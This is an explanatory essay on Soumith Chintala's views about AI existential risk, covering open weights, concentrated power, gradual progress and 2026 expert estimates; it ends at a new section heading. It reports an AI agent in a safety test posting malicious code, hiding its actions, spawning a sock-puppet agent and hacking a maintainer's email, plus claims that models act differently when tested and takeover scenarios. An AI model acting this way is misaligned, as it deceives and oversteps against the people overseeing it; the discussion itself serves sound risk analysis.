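# Soumith Chintala's views on existential risk from AI

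## What Chintala has said about AI risk, and where

Soumith Chintala is an engineer and AI researcher who co-created PyTorch, the free software library that most of the field uses to build and train neural networks. He spent eleven years at Meta and has been chief technology officer of Thinking Machines Lab, an AI start-up, since January 2026. He has often spoken about who should control AI and who should get to use it, but he has made no known statement on whether AI could wipe out humanity. There is therefore little evidence for counting him among the sceptics of existential risk from AI (the risk of human extinction or of a permanent, drastic loss of humanity's future), as people sometimes do.

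### Career

Chintala grew up in Hyderabad and earned an engineering degree at VIT Vellore, then a master's in computer science at New York University. There he worked in the lab of Yann LeCun, a neural network pioneer who later led Facebook's AI research and became one of the best-known critics of fears that AI will cause human extinction. Chintala's projects in the lab were practical computer vision work, such as detecting pedestrians and reading printed characters, according to AI Engineer's conference biography *Soumith Chintala*. He joined Facebook AI Research in 2014.

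PyTorch followed in January 2017. In *Decisions and Pivots on PyTorch*, published on its fifth birthday, Chintala (2022) recalled that the team had started small and built it for researchers. Researchers could write a model in Python, run it step by step and inspect it when something went wrong, which was harder with rival tools at the time. PyTorch spread well beyond research. In *Leaving Meta and PyTorch*, published when he resigned in November 2025, Chintala (2025) put its adoption in AI at more than 90%. He described his job as one of the industry's "most leveraged seats", admitted that such power is hard to give up, and said he wanted to do something small again.

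Chintala joined Thinking Machines Lab, founded by former OpenAI chief technology officer Mira Murati, as a member of the technical staff. On 14 January 2026, Murati announced that the company had parted ways with Barret Zoph and that Chintala would be its new technology chief (New India Abroad, 2026). Kahn and Goldman (2026) reported in *Wave of defections from former OpenAI CTO Mira Murati’s $12 billion startup* that several key employees were going back to OpenAI that week.

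### The 2023 dispute over extinction

In March 2023 the Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit, published an open letter asking laboratories to pause their most ambitious AI training runs for six months. Its signatories included Elon Musk and Yoshua Bengio, a Turing Award winner. In May the Center for AI Safety, a US nonprofit, asked experts to sign a one-sentence statement that mitigating "the risk of extinction from AI should be a global priority", alongside pandemics and nuclear war. The heads of OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Anthropic signed it. Critics called people with such fears "doomers", an informal and often dismissive term for those who think AI is likely to cause catastrophe.

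Some prominent researchers responded directly to the May statement. Andrew Ng, who once led the Google Brain research team, replied the following week in a newsletter titled *Existential Risk? I Don't Get It!*, calling for a conversation about realistic risks. Employees of the leading labs have since joined the argument, publishing a letter in July 2026 about being able to pace AI development. Zvi Mowshowitz's *Frontier Lab Employee Open Letter* lists OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, among the signatories.

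Chintala enters this dispute indirectly, through his support for open models. An open-weight model is an AI model whose trained parameters (its "weights") anyone can download, run and modify, while outsiders can use a closed model only through its developer's service. This matters to people who worry about catastrophe because a developer can restrict or switch off a closed model but cannot recall weights that thousands of people have copied. A strong advocate of open weights therefore seems, at first glance, not to share their worry. Both of Chintala's employers have released open-weight models. Meta released the Llama family, and his present company, Thinking Machines Lab, announced its first in *Inkling* (2026).

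### The record in date order

Chintala keeps a list of his talks and interviews on his website. For 2023, the year of both letters, it lists two long podcast interviews, with The Gradient in March and Gradient Dissent in July. The second came out about six weeks after the extinction statement. Its topic list, in Weights & Biases' *Exploring PyTorch and Open-Source Communities*, includes the debate between open and closed AI but not extinction or either letter. However, a topic list is a weak guide to an hour-long interview and would probably leave out a passing remark.

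Chintala's fullest statement is in Latent Space's *Open Source AI is AI we can Trust* (2024), an 80-minute podcast published with a transcript in March 2024. Much of it concerns chips and software. The discussion of risk began when a host read back Chintala's post from the year before, which complained that a single company's closed effort "rate limits against people's imaginations and needs". Chintala replied at length that open models would lead to better outcomes for society, and that closed ones concentrate power in a way that is hard to trust. He also briefly discussed the claim that closed models are safer, and suggested that people's views on it depend a good deal on whether they grew up in a society they could trust. He did not say which dangers he thought defenders of closed models had in mind.

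Later in the conversation the hosts asked him about artificial general intelligence (AGI), or AI that matches people across most intellectual work, though definitions vary. He doubted that anyone understands the term well and expected progress towards it to be continuous. The host had asked only whether user feedback would help open models reach AGI, and Chintala answered that without discussing loss of control over such a system. He mentioned neither extinction nor "doomers" in his remarks on openness, trust or AGI. The transcript is rough, with "closers models" where he plainly said "closed source models", so it is more reliable for his meaning than for his exact wording.

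In June 2024 Chintala spoke at a New York meetup organised by the venture capital firm Lightspeed, which published a write-up, *Highlights from #GenNYC* (2024), with quotations edited for clarity. He seems less partisan there than on the podcast. He would not predict whether open or closed AI would win, and he granted that a product built on OpenAI's models would probably be smoother and better integrated. The harm he discussed was legal and cultural. OpenAI had just withdrawn a synthetic voice that sounded a lot like the actress Scarlett Johansson, and Chintala welcomed the dispute because it would let people organise and decide which rights they wanted to preserve. He also said that AI had not yet reached "the upper level of intelligence", but did not say whether that prospect worried him.

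A month later he gave a keynote, *Unapologetically Open Science*, in Vienna at ICML, one of the main conferences on machine learning. In the abstract (Chintala, 2024), he wrote that AI had become a closed and proprietary field over five years, and he called the trend "alarming for scientific progress", which is strong language by his standards. He blamed pressures including the cost of energy and capital, geopolitics, and the disruption of old conventions about intellectual property.

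No remark by Chintala has surfaced on SB 1047, a California bill that gave him an obvious occasion that same summer to comment on catastrophic risk. State senator Scott Wiener's bill would have required developers of very large models to test them and certify that they were unlikely to cause major harms. Critics feared that the added liability would discourage Meta from releasing open-weight models, according to Understanding AI's *A California bill could seriously limit open-weight AI models*, so the bill touched both Chintala's employer and the cause he cares most about. Fortune (2024) named Ng, Fei-Fei Li and LeCun among its opponents. LeCun and at least three people who gave Meta as their employer also signed an *Open Letter* asking Governor Gavin Newsom to veto it. Chintala is not among the letter's 228 signatories, but this shows very little, since plenty of people who disliked the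 bill never signed anything. Newsom vetoed it in September (*A Victory for Innovation and Open Source*).

In his next substantial talk, in early 2025, Chintala used the word "catastrophic" to describe harmful actions by personal AI agents, programs that act on a user's behalf. Chintala (2025), in *What does it take to build a personal, local, private AI Agent*, told an audience of engineers that these agents belong on a machine at home under the user's control. Near the end he listed what was still missing, including good "catastrophic action classifiers", by which he meant software that recognises such an action before the agent takes it. He explained that most mistakes do no damage, since an agent that opens the wrong Wikipedia page can simply go back. His example of a damaging mistake was an agent that sets out to reorder Tide Pods, a laundry detergent, and buys a Tesla. He wanted agents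 to spot such actions in advance and perhaps notify the user instead, and he said researchers were not doing enough on the problem.

The catastrophe in that talk is a ruinous purchase. Quoted without the example, the phrase could be mistaken for a comment on existential risk, either taking it seriously or dismissing it. Chintala's own list dates the talk to June 2024, but the organiser's page places it at a 2025 summit, and in the talk he mentions running R1, which the Chinese company DeepSeek released in January 2025.

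Chintala's social media posts from around that time are about tools. On Bluesky, between November 2024 and March 2025, he wrote about robot simulators, video-decoding software and smart glasses, under a profile that reads "AI is delicious when it is accessible and open-source." In December 2024 he pleaded for models that could use a computer as well as a person does, so he wanted more capability, at least of that kind. In his farewell to Meta eleven months later, he wrote at length about colleagues and open source and thanked LeCun for building the early research lab, but he didn't mention AI risk.

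The remaining sources are recordings. They include the two podcasts from 2023, the video of the ICML keynote, and a July 2025 session that Chintala lists, on scaling AI infrastructure, with the interviewer Dwarkesh Patel. Patel often asks his guests about AGI and its dangers, so this session is perhaps the most likely to contain an overlooked remark on AI risk, though its title suggests a conversation about data centres.

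### What his words imply, and what others attribute to him

Chintala has said that he thinks open models are better for society. He also seems to give little weight to the safety case for keeping models closed, since on the podcast he explained where he thinks that opinion comes from but did not discuss its merits.

Everything Chintala has said about openness is consistent with thinking extinction unlikely, but also with thinking it a real danger. A person might favour open weights because they regard extinction as science fiction, or because they take the risk seriously and think it would be even more dangerous for two or three companies to hold all the powerful systems. His belief in continuous progress does not settle the question either, because a gradual process can end badly. His talk on agents is evidence against the idea that he thinks AI is safe by default, since he told a room full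 of people building agents that the safeguards were not good enough.

In AI safety, alignment means making an AI system pursue what people intend or value, and many people who fear extinction from AI do so because they think nobody knows how to do that reliably. On the podcast, Chintala said that if you want "human aligned" AI, you want all humans to give feedback. That is a view about whose values should count. He did not address whether feedback of any kind would keep a very capable system under control.

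Chintala's reputation as a sceptic probably comes partly from his association with LeCun and Meta. He trained under LeCun and worked for Meta while it was giving Llama away, so it is easy to attribute their views to him. Sometimes he was speaking for the company. He told the podcast's hosts that Facebook had opened an AI lab because AI was a bottleneck for its products, and that the company did not mind who owned the advances. He gave much the same account of the decision to release Llama at the Lightspeed event. Those were Meta's reasons as he understood them as one of its senior engineers. He distinguished his own view when he said he would push for open source "regardless of what I get paid for".

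The same caution applies to his current job at Thinking Machines Lab. The company describes its mission as building AI that "extends human will and judgment", and it released Inkling's weights so that people could make the model their own. This is consistent with what Chintala said in 2024, and he may well have helped make the decision. But the announcement was the company's, and he has not published what risks, if any, he considered before the release.

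## Concentrated control as the danger he names

Chintala objects to closed AI mainly on political grounds, because it leaves a powerful technology with a few companies that the rest of the world has little reason to trust. Concentrated power can be an existential risk if nobody can ever remove the people who hold it and humanity's future is permanently worse as a result. Chintala has not called it an existential risk, and in the Latent Space interview he did not say how much harm such power could do or whether the harm would last.

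### The argument in the interview

Chintala said that from about 2010 to 2017 the research community put growing pressure on AI labs to share their work, but that the trend reversed with large language models, as OpenAI and others stopped sharing. He thought this was bad for science, because researchers who work in isolation come to believe their own claims, and bad for access, because a student in India with no money cannot pay for a closed model.

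His argument about power has roughly these steps:

1. Closed AI puts power in the hands of two or three providers.
2. Power that centralised is hard to trust.
3. The people who run the providers live in a Silicon Valley bubble, and what they decide there is unlikely to be best for everyone.
4. AI that is aligned with humans needs feedback from all humans, so all humans need access to it.
5. Open models therefore lead to better outcomes for society.

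As an example of the bubble, he said that friends in Silicon Valley talk about Dyson spheres, hypothetical structures that would capture a star's entire energy, while most of the world neither knows nor cares about them. He also liked that people use open models in ways Silicon Valley's politics would not allow, though he granted that some of those uses may be bad.

Chintala also attributed the disagreement to upbringing. He said that people who grew up assuming their government was corrupt tend to prefer open models, while more trusting people tend to prefer closed ones.

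In his 2025 talk on personal agents, Chintala applied the same distrust to a provider's control over a single user. He imagined a shopping agent whose provider quietly makes it buy only from sellers that pay kickbacks. He also worried that people could be punished for "thought crimes", meaning questions they might ask an intimate assistant but would never say aloud, which the provider's logs might keep. In both examples the system does what its owner wants and the user is harmed, whereas many arguments about extinction concern a system that its owner cannot control.

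### Testing the steps

The first step is fairly secure, at least for the most capable models. In *Concentration of power in AI is a risk, not a solution*, Andy Konwinski, a co-founder of the data company Databricks, put the full cost of training a new frontier model in the billions of dollars. But that cost also limits how much open weights can do about concentrated control. Chintala said that volunteers could not produce such models, and that a large company has to pay for them and give them away. A few companies therefore still decide whether new models get built, even though open weights let more people use the existing ones.

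Production does spread a little when developers train on data generated by other developers' open models. Thinking Machines did this in the last phase of training Inkling, using data from models including Kimi K2.5, from the Chinese lab Moonshot AI, according to Axios' *Mira Murati's Thinking Machines debuts first AI model* (2026). In 2025, Chintala predicted that open models would overtake closed ones per dollar invested because their developers build on each other's work in this way.

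His explanation by upbringing is a much weaker argument. Knowing why someone holds a belief does not show whether it is true, and the explanation applies to both camps. A distrustful childhood would count against the case for open models as much as a trusting one counts against the case for closed models. Chintala may have seen this, since he spoke of people's "innate biases" in general and then said which camp he was in. On a more charitable reading, people who have lived under a corrupt government know something about how institutions fail. Their experience would be evidence about institutions, but not about how much damage a stranger could do with a downloaded model. He also gave no data for the link with childhood.

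The bubble is a good reason to involve outsiders in decisions about AI, but it is weak evidence about whether the insiders' fears are correct. A virologist's warning can be right even though most people never think about virology, and the same is true of a warning from someone who thinks about Dyson spheres.

Chintala himself pointed out that access to open models does not by itself produce feedback. He guessed that developers of these models received feedback on less than 1% of usage, partly because popular programs for running them had no feedback buttons. He proposed a central "sinkhole" for ratings, perhaps funded by Hugging Face, a company that hosts open models, with researchers filtering out spam. Whoever ran the filter would have a good deal of influence over whose opinions counted, so his proposal would bring back some of the centralisation he objects to.

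The larger difficulty is that feedback would not be a method of control even if everyone on Earth rated a model's answers. Training on those ratings would push the model towards answers that people approve of, and a very capable system might learn to win approval while pursuing something else, especially in work that the raters could not check. Adding raters does not help if the system fools them all in the same way. Broad feedback still has some value for safety, because it could expose failures that a small team of testers would miss.

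Thinking Machines, Chintala's present company, developed a similar idea in *The Future Worth Building Is Human*, a July 2026 essay without an individual byline. The essay argued for "decentralized alignment", warning that if one lab sets the values of everyone's AI, that lab becomes "a locus of power to be captured". The company would prefer many AIs with different owners, disagreeing and competing. This would make it harder for one company to impose its values on everyone, but any one of those AIs could still escape its owner's control. The company conceded that the power to shape a model deeply can also be used for ill.

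### The case against releasing weights, and the answers to it

No prominent critic appears to have answered Chintala by name, so the replies here are to arguments like his. His own company, Thinking Machines, accepts two of the main replies. In *A Safe Path to Open Weights*, published after Inkling's release, it wrote that releasing weights is irreversible and that users can remove a model's safety training by fine-tuning it, which means training it a little further on examples they choose. Fine-tuning lets a hospital adapt a model to its records, but it also lets a criminal remove the model's refusals. The company concluded that "releasing weights indiscriminately is not a safe path forward", which is more cautious than anything Chintala said in 2024.

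An older argument comes from Ilya Sutskever, a co-founder of OpenAI. In December 2015 the blogger Scott Alexander published *Should AI Be Open?*, which criticized OpenAI's plan to share its work. Demis Hassabis, the head of DeepMind, sent the essay to Elon Musk and asked for his counter-arguments, as the thread published by Internal Tech Emails shows. Sutskever's response, dated 2 January 2016, dealt with a hard takeoff, a very fast jump from roughly human-level AI to AI far beyond it. He argued that if this happens and safe AI is harder to build than unsafe AI, open-sourcing everything makes it easy for "someone unscrupulous" with an overwhelming amount of hardware to build the unsafe kind. He concluded that OpenAI should become less open as it got closer to building AI, in a passage that Willison (2024) reproduced.

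The argument holds only if all of its conditions do, and Chintala, who expects continuous progress, would presumably reject the first. Sutskever's worry also applies more directly to the open science that Chintala defended at ICML than to open weights. Alexander has since explained that he and other early critics pictured AI as algorithms that could leak, so that anyone who had them could run a frontier lab. Training turned out to need enormous computing power, and a person who downloads a model today can use it but cannot easily build its successor.

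The email also gives Chintala's side some support, because it shows why someone might find a company like OpenAI hard to trust. Sutskever wrote that sharing everything was right in the short and possibly medium term "for recruitment purposes", so within weeks of OpenAI's launch its founders were privately discussing when to share less. OpenAI published the line in March 2024, the same month as Chintala's interview, as evidence that Musk had understood this.

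Advocates of openness usually answer safety objections by arguing that public scrutiny helps. Mozilla's *Joint Statement on AI Safety and Openness* accepts that people can abuse open models, but says the same is true of proprietary technology and that public access makes technology safer. This argument has some merit. Thinking Machines notes that researchers learned how shallow refusals are, and how easily an attacker can remove them, only because they could study open weights directly. But the comparison with ordinary software is imperfect, because a software project can ship a repaired version that most users will install, whereas someone who wants the dangerous version of a model can keep it.

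### The open-weights letter of 2026

The dispute became much more prominent in July 2026, after the Chinese open-weight model Kimi K3 came close to the best American systems. Reports suggested that US officials might ban American companies from using Chinese open-weight models. On 24 July a group of companies published Microsoft's *Open Weights and American AI Leadership* (2026), a letter urging the US government not to restrict open weights. By 3 August more than 270 companies and organisations had signed it. Google and OpenAI were among them, while Anthropic was the most prominent holdout, according to Axios' *Anthropic CEO Dario Amodei says he does not support open-weight AI ban* (2026). Thinking Machines Lab is not on the list of signatories.

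The signatories conceded that developers lose control of weights after releasing them and that modified versions are difficult to trace or reverse, but argued that defenders need models of comparable strength because attackers already use advanced AI. They also argued that outsiders may never notice when a closed model fails, and that relying on a few such models creates "single points of failure". This is close to Chintala's complaint about two or three providers, although the signatories wrote mainly about American leadership and competition rather than about people like a student in India.

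Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, replied three days later on the company's website. He said that Anthropic had never advocated a ban, and he agreed that open weights widen access and strengthen competition. But he doubted that broad access necessarily helps defenders more than attackers. He feared that a capable model might help someone quickly turn a pandemic-level virus into a weapon, while a defence would take years to deploy even in the best case. He wanted mandatory safety testing for all sufficiently capable models, open and closed.

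Amodei fears concentrated power too, but mainly power held by authoritarian governments, which might use AI to gain permanent military superiority or repress their own people. He pointed out that the most dangerous model might be one a state trains in secret. Chintala's remedy does little about that case, since releasing other models' weights would not by itself eliminate the secret one.

Alexander returned to the subject in August with Astral Codex Ten's *Open Questions On Open Weights*. He worries about AI takeover and thinks that nobody can permanently align an open model, because anyone can retrain it, but he remained neutral on a ban. He argued that nobody knows how to align closed models either, and that if the big companies do work it out, their lead of about six months over open models would give them time to warn everyone and prepare. On misuse, he expects governments to act after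 a first, limited disaster. He noted that the median bioterrorism incident by a non-state group on Wikipedia's list killed no one, and that AI would make such attacks twice as effective before it made them a thousand times as effective.

Alexander acknowledged the main weakness of this, which is that attacks are rare and AI is improving quickly, so there might be no small attack to serve as a warning. Another weakness is that a ban after the first attack would come too late for the weights already in circulation, including those the attacker used.

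Four other writers that summer took the danger of concentrated power as seriously as Chintala does, and none of them dismissed catastrophic risk. Konwinski accepted that AI could enable biological weapons and might pose "species-scale risks". He thought these risks were a reason to involve more researchers, because safety depends on people finding each other's mistakes. He proposed a publicly supported research commons with enough computing power to work at the frontier.

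Parth Asawa and Joseph Gonzalez also wanted new public-interest institutions to give trusted outside researchers secure access to the inner workings of models without releasing every model publicly. In *Unsafe AI or Consolidated Power* (June 2026), they identified what may be the hardest problem for Chintala's position. An open model as strong as the best closed ones would spread power, but nobody can yet enforce safeguards on a model after its release. A weaker open model would avoid that safety problem but leave power concentrated.

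Salvatore Sanfilippo, who created the database Redis and blogs as antirez, replied to Amodei directly. He thinks a human extinction event is possible, but he ranks open weights as the mildest of the risks. He argued that the first serious accident is likely to happen inside a frontier lab during testing, and that one employee with the wrong goals could leak a closed model, which is only a few terabytes of data. Developers release open models after testing, when similarly capable closed ones have usually been available for a while. He most fears a few chief executives making choices for all of humanity without any legitimacy.

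His point about leaks shows that closed models are less secure than they look, but it does not show that release is safe. A leak may never happen, whereas a release certainly gives everyone access to the weights. Sanfilippo also shows that someone can fear extinction, distrust the big labs much as Chintala does, and still defend open weights.

### Evidence on misuse

Experiments can partly answer how much a freely available model would help an attacker, and the best public evidence for biology is a randomised trial. For *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology*, Hong, Kleinman and colleagues (2026) recruited 153 people with little laboratory experience and gave them five tasks that together resemble building a virus from its genetic sequence. Participants worked alone in a real laboratory for up to 39 four-hour sessions over eight weeks in the summer of 2025. About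 half could use only the internet, while the others could also use the leading models from Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI, with the safety classifiers switched off.

The models made no significant difference to the main result. Four of the 77 people with AI (5.2%) completed the three core tasks, against five of the 76 without it (6.6%). The AI group did somewhat better at growing cells (68.8% succeeded, against 55.3%) and was ahead at 21 of the 22 intermediate steps the researchers tracked. When the researchers pooled the data afterwards, they estimated that AI made success on a typical task about 1.4 times as likely, with a plausible range from 0.74 to 2.62. The models often supplied wrong DNA sequences, and both groups named YouTube as their most helpful resource.

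This is mildly reassuring about open weights, since a model without safety classifiers is close to what someone would have after downloading an open model and removing its safeguards. But only nine people finished the core tasks, so the trial could not rule out a doubling of the success rate. It also tested novices, and a trained biologist might gain more or less from the same help. The models it used are now old, and if Alexander is right about the six-month gap, open models of roughly that strength have been available since early 2026.

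Closed models have become more capable since the trial. In its September 2026 system card for Claude Opus 5.5, Anthropic treated the model as reaching the lower of its thresholds for chemical and biological weapons, which covers non-novel weapons. This is compatible with the trial, because Opus 5.5 is about a year newer and a company can apply a threshold as a precaution before anyone has shown that novices succeed in a laboratory. But it makes the trial a poor guide to what an open model as capable as Opus 5.5 would do.

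Thinking Machines had to make this judgement for Inkling. It trained versions of the model to comply with harmful requests and tested them on chemical, biological, nuclear and cyber tasks. It also had outside organisations look for dangerous capabilities, including signs of scheming and sabotage. Thinking Machines concluded that the release was unlikely to add material risk beyond that of existing open-weight models. That test is sensible for one release, but it is a poor guide to the total risk, because every model that passes becomes part of the baseline for the next. The company expects to change its approach as its models near the frontier, where an open model would do the most to reduce the concentration of power that worries Chintala.

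## Gradual progress, present harms and uncertain catastrophe

Chintala expects AI to improve gradually. Apart from concentrated power, most of the harms he has named are ones people already experience. He can hold these views without dismissing the risk of extinction, although many people who share them do dismiss it. Gradual progress makes a sudden AI takeover less likely, but it is much weaker evidence against a slow one. He has never said how present harms compare with a possible catastrophe.

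### AGI and the electricity example

When the Latent Space hosts asked Chintala about AGI, he objected to how they had put the question. He said some people take AGI to mean AI that powers something like 40% of world economic output, and he asked whether electricity powers 40%. The answer depends on how you count, because almost every business would stop without electricity, so its share could be close to 100%, but customers' spending on it is a small fraction of the world economy. If people cannot agree on the figure for electricity, they will not know when AI reaches 40%.

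In Chintala's view, people can notice whether a new version of AI helps them more than the last one, so he expected "the whole process of how we think we got to AGI" to be "continuous and not discontinuous". This is mostly a claim about how people will recognise AGI, and he gave no date or rate of progress. He took a similar view of home robots, which he estimated were five to seven years from commercial use. He said "it's just work" and saw no obvious need for breakthroughs.

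The electricity example is a good objection to defining AGI by its share of the economy, but warnings about catastrophe do not depend on that definition. In *Reasoning through arguments against taking AI safety seriously*, Bengio defined AGI as AI that is at least as good as a human expert at basically any cognitive task. He added that AI could become dangerous without covering all human abilities, and that matching the best people at AI research would be enough.

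Three months after the podcast, at the Lightspeed event, Chintala predicted that the returns from adding data and computing power would run out. "It's not clear when it's going to over-saturate," he said. "But it's going to happen." He was answering a question about whether anyone could compete with Meta, not one about safety. As long as smarter models need ever more data and computing power, the richest companies have the advantage. He also pointed out that a model might be 30% smarter and still not be worth offering if it cost ten times as much to run.

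Progress had not stalled two years later. METR (2026), a research group that measures what AI models can do, tested Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5 on 38 of its hardest software tasks before the model's release in June 2026. Mythos 5 solved some tasks that no public model had solved in METR's tests, and METR thought the results were consistent with a "roughly on-trend capability advancement". METR also thought Mythos 5 probably could not fully and reliably automate weeks-long frontier research projects, though the tasks were too easy to show the model's upper limit.

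These results fit Chintala's expectation of continuous progress. They do not refute his prediction of saturation, since he gave no date, but an undated prediction is little use for judging risk. Saturation would be reassuring only if it came before AI became dangerous and if better algorithms did not keep improving models on the same hardware.

### What gradual progress would and would not rule out

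Gradual progress is evidence against a hard takeoff, the scenario in Sutskever's 2016 email. If each system is only slightly better than the last, developers can find faults in weak systems before they build strong ones. No lab is likely to gain an overwhelming lead from a single discovery, and the public has a chance to see things going wrong in time to fix them.

However, continuous progress can be very fast. A quantity that doubles every four months never jumps, but it grows eightfold in a year and 512-fold in three. Bengio thought that once a company had trained an AI that matched the best human AI researchers, it could run hundreds of thousands of copies without rest, and AI might then go from human level to far beyond it in months. Each system along the way might be only modestly better than the one before. For a government that needs years to pass a law, this would be much like a jump.

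People can also lose control one step at a time. Suppose a company lets an AI draft its contracts, then lets it negotiate them because it negotiates better than the staff, and eventually stops hiring people who could check the results. Competitors do the same to keep up, and so do government departments. Each step helps somebody, which is the test Chintala said people would apply to a new version of AI, and there is no obvious moment to stop. Eventually nobody may have the skill or the power to take the decisions back. If the systems are by then pursuing goals that people do not share, the loss of control could be permanent, which would be an existential catastrophe even without a sudden leap in AI's abilities.

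Thinking Machines describes shaping the goals of advanced AI as "a continuous process of feedback, learning, and realignment". This is a sensible answer to slow drift as long as people can still recognise bad behaviour and correct it. It would work much less well if systems learned to behave well only during tests.

Steady overall progress can also hide abrupt changes in particular abilities. Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026) lists among the limitations of its safety case the possibility that relevant capabilities and propensities "might change suddenly with scale". Even without an abrupt change, it can be hard to tell when a model has crossed a safety threshold. In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR agreed that the catastrophic risk from Anthropic's mid-July models was low but found it plausible that they had already crossed the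 company's early warning threshold. Chintala's doubt that anyone will know when AGI arrives seems to apply to safety thresholds too, which is a reason to set them well below the level at which the danger begins.

### The harms he names

The harm Chintala raises most often is lack of access. On the podcast he said that as a student in India he learned for "zero dollars" as knowledge became less centralised, and had only a slow mobile connection at college. He said such a student would not even understand an open model's licence, but that being able to use the model would be "very transformative".

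Open weights solve only part of this problem. Inkling, the model Thinking Machines Lab released in July 2026, has 975 billion parameters. At two bytes each, they would fill nearly two terabytes of memory, far more than a laptop has. The student can download the model for free but would have to either pay someone to run it or use a smaller model.

His second complaint is that models carry the biases of one region. At the Lightspeed event he said that a single prompt for every user isn't ideal, and the write-up cites ChatGPT's failure to understand local sensitivities as an example. It also paraphrases him as saying that a Californian provider may have biases that don't work for much of the world, and that developers can adapt open models to local markets faster.

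He was more cheerful about disputes over artists' copyright and people's rights to their own likeness, such as the one over the Scarlett Johansson voice, because they show when AI is out of step with current social norms. Under this trial-and-error approach, a company does something people dislike, they object, and society works out a rule. It worked tolerably well for Johansson because she could complain and OpenAI could withdraw the voice. It would not work for a catastrophe that left nobody able to object, but Chintala was talking about creative rights and did not suggest that it would.

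Chintala has not ranked any of these harms against catastrophe in any known statement. He talks about access and copyright, but he has not argued, as some critics do, that extinction is a distraction. The computer scientist Melanie Mitchell, for example, argued at the Munk Debate on AI in Toronto in June 2023 that talk of existential risk draws attention away from problems such as misinformation and bias.

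For this reason, some people have asked Bengio to stop discussing catastrophe. He replied that nobody tells climate campaigners to be quiet for the sake of child labourers, and that people worried about present harms and people worried about future ones both want public oversight of AI. He is right that a society can discuss two problems at once, but money and researchers' time are limited, so someone has to decide how much each problem should get.

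### Expected deaths and the disputed probability

One way to decide is to multiply the size of each possible harm by its probability, which gives its expected value. Suppose, for example, that there is a 10% chance that uncontrolled AI will kill all 8 billion people in the next 20 years. The expected death toll is 0.1 × 8 billion, or 800 million, roughly ten times that of the Second World War. By this measure, even a certain harm to people's incomes or copyrights looks small. A one-in-a-million risk would still give 8,000 expected deaths, and the calculation leaves out everyone who might have lived later.

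The obvious objection is that the 10% has no sound basis. With a probability of one in a trillion, the same calculation gives 0.008 deaths, and there would be no reason to think about the subject again. The multiplication is correct in both cases, so the disagreement is about the probability.

Andrew Ng argued in The Batch's *Exaggerated Fear of AI Is Causing Real Harm* that nobody has made a proper case for a high risk of extinction from AI. He had sought out people who feared extinction and asked them how it might happen, but found their answers vague. He wrote that they amounted to "it could happen", which he could no more disprove than he could prove that radio waves from Earth won't lead aliens to wipe us out. He also thought the fear was doing harm by putting students off careers in AI and encouraging licensing rules that would hold back open-source development. Chintala shares Ng's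 enthusiasm for open source but has not publicly made this argument about extinction.

Bengio answers such arguments by saying that uncertainty calls for precaution. Nobody knows how to make a smarter-than-human AI behave as its developers intend, and it could kill everyone. He therefore thinks anyone who says there is nothing to worry about needs very strong evidence, and he finds that they mostly offer intuitions. He accepts that no one has a quantitative model of the risk, but he cites a December 2023 survey in which the median AI researcher gave a 5% chance of extinction-level harm. If that harm meant everyone dying, this would be 400 million expected deaths. Bengio trusts such figures to some extent, much as he would trust economists' long-term forecasts, but says they should not drive policy on their own.

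He also rejects the comparison with Pascal's wager, the argument that even a tiny chance of an infinite loss should decide what we do. He argues that a 5% chance is not tiny and that a loss can be unacceptable without being infinite.

Bengio is more convincing on whether to take the risk seriously. Ng's comparison with aliens is weak, because there is no sign of aliens, whereas several companies are openly trying to build AI that outperforms people. But a survey of researchers only collects opinions, and there is no record of past AI catastrophes to check them against. The principle of precaution also doesn't determine which policy to choose. Someone who fears two or three companies controlling AI could use it to oppose closed models as readily as Bengio uses it to oppose releasing dangerous ones. His argument therefore supports research and testing more strongly than any particular rule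 about open weights.

### Expert judgements in late 2026

Some experts now give estimates far higher than 5%. Paul Christiano, who helped invent the technique of training AI on people's ratings of its answers, gave the Hinton Lectures in Toronto in November 2026, shortly after joining the OpenAI Foundation's board. According to Wells (2026), in *Driverless*, he began by warning of "a high risk of an AI takeover within the next 3 years". He put the risk at "something like a coin flip" if development continues as fast as possible, and said he hoped governments would slow it down.

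Christiano used "takeover" to mean that AI systems pursuing their own goals would be in charge, and that trying to stop them would be like a private citizen trying to stop the US military. He thought many people would quite likely die, and that even if they didn't, a takeover would end human self-determination. His definition does not use the term AGI, so Chintala's objection to that term does not affect it.

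Christiano then told the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel that the risk of AI takeover within a year was closer to 10% than to 1% (Patel, 2026, *Paul Christiano*). He put the chance that AI would be much better than people at almost everything by then at about one in three, if nobody slowed down. In this fast scenario, AI speeds up its own development. Chintala's remarks from 2024 suggest nothing so abrupt. Christiano wants the labs to pause work on better algorithms until they can keep their models and methods from being stolen. "I think they should stop that right now," he said (Constantin, 2026, *OpenAI board member puts AI takeover risk next year at about 10%*).

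Some of Chintala's evidence comes from existing systems. In *'Sock puppets'*, Field (2026) reported Chintala's account of a test of Anthropic's Claude by the UK AI Security Institute. To complete a challenge, a Claude agent posted malicious code on GitHub, a site where programmers share their work. When the project's maintainer got in its way, the agent hid what it had done, created a second agent that posed as an ordinary user to support its request, and hacked the maintainer's email. This was far short of a takeover, but much more serious than accidentally buying a Tesla, Chintala's example of an agent's catastrophic mistake. The software he wanted, which would flag such actions in advance, would have to catch an agent that was trying to avoid notice.

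According to *Expert warns AI could create confusion to undermine governments* (Gibbs, 2026), Christiano also said that AI systems can detect when someone is testing them and already adjust their behaviour. If so, gradual progress will provide fewer warnings than one might hope. He added that a system resisting control could recruit human allies and confuse the public about who was to blame, making it harder for a government to respond even if it had noticed the problem in time.

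METR was less alarmed about the models Anthropic had in July. In *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*, Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026) assessed the company's claim that its models posed a low risk of catastrophic harm from pursuing goals nobody intended. Their best guess was that the claim was right, mainly because the models' capabilities were limited and less because of safeguards or alignment training. They called the company's report "far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment" and were not confident that its methods would detect a higher risk.

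The review was fairly lightweight, and METR based it only on Anthropic's internal version of the report. Anthropic could have vetoed or redacted the review but did neither. Examples that Anthropic left out of the public version made the reviewers think the company's monitoring was weaker than outsiders would assume.

This does not contradict Christiano, who was mostly talking about systems that developers might build over the next few years, but it makes gradual progress less comforting. If Anthropic's models were safe in July mainly because they were not yet capable of great harm, the steady improvement Chintala expects will slowly remove that protection, and safeguards and alignment will have to improve at least as quickly to replace it.

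## How his position compares with Yann LeCun's

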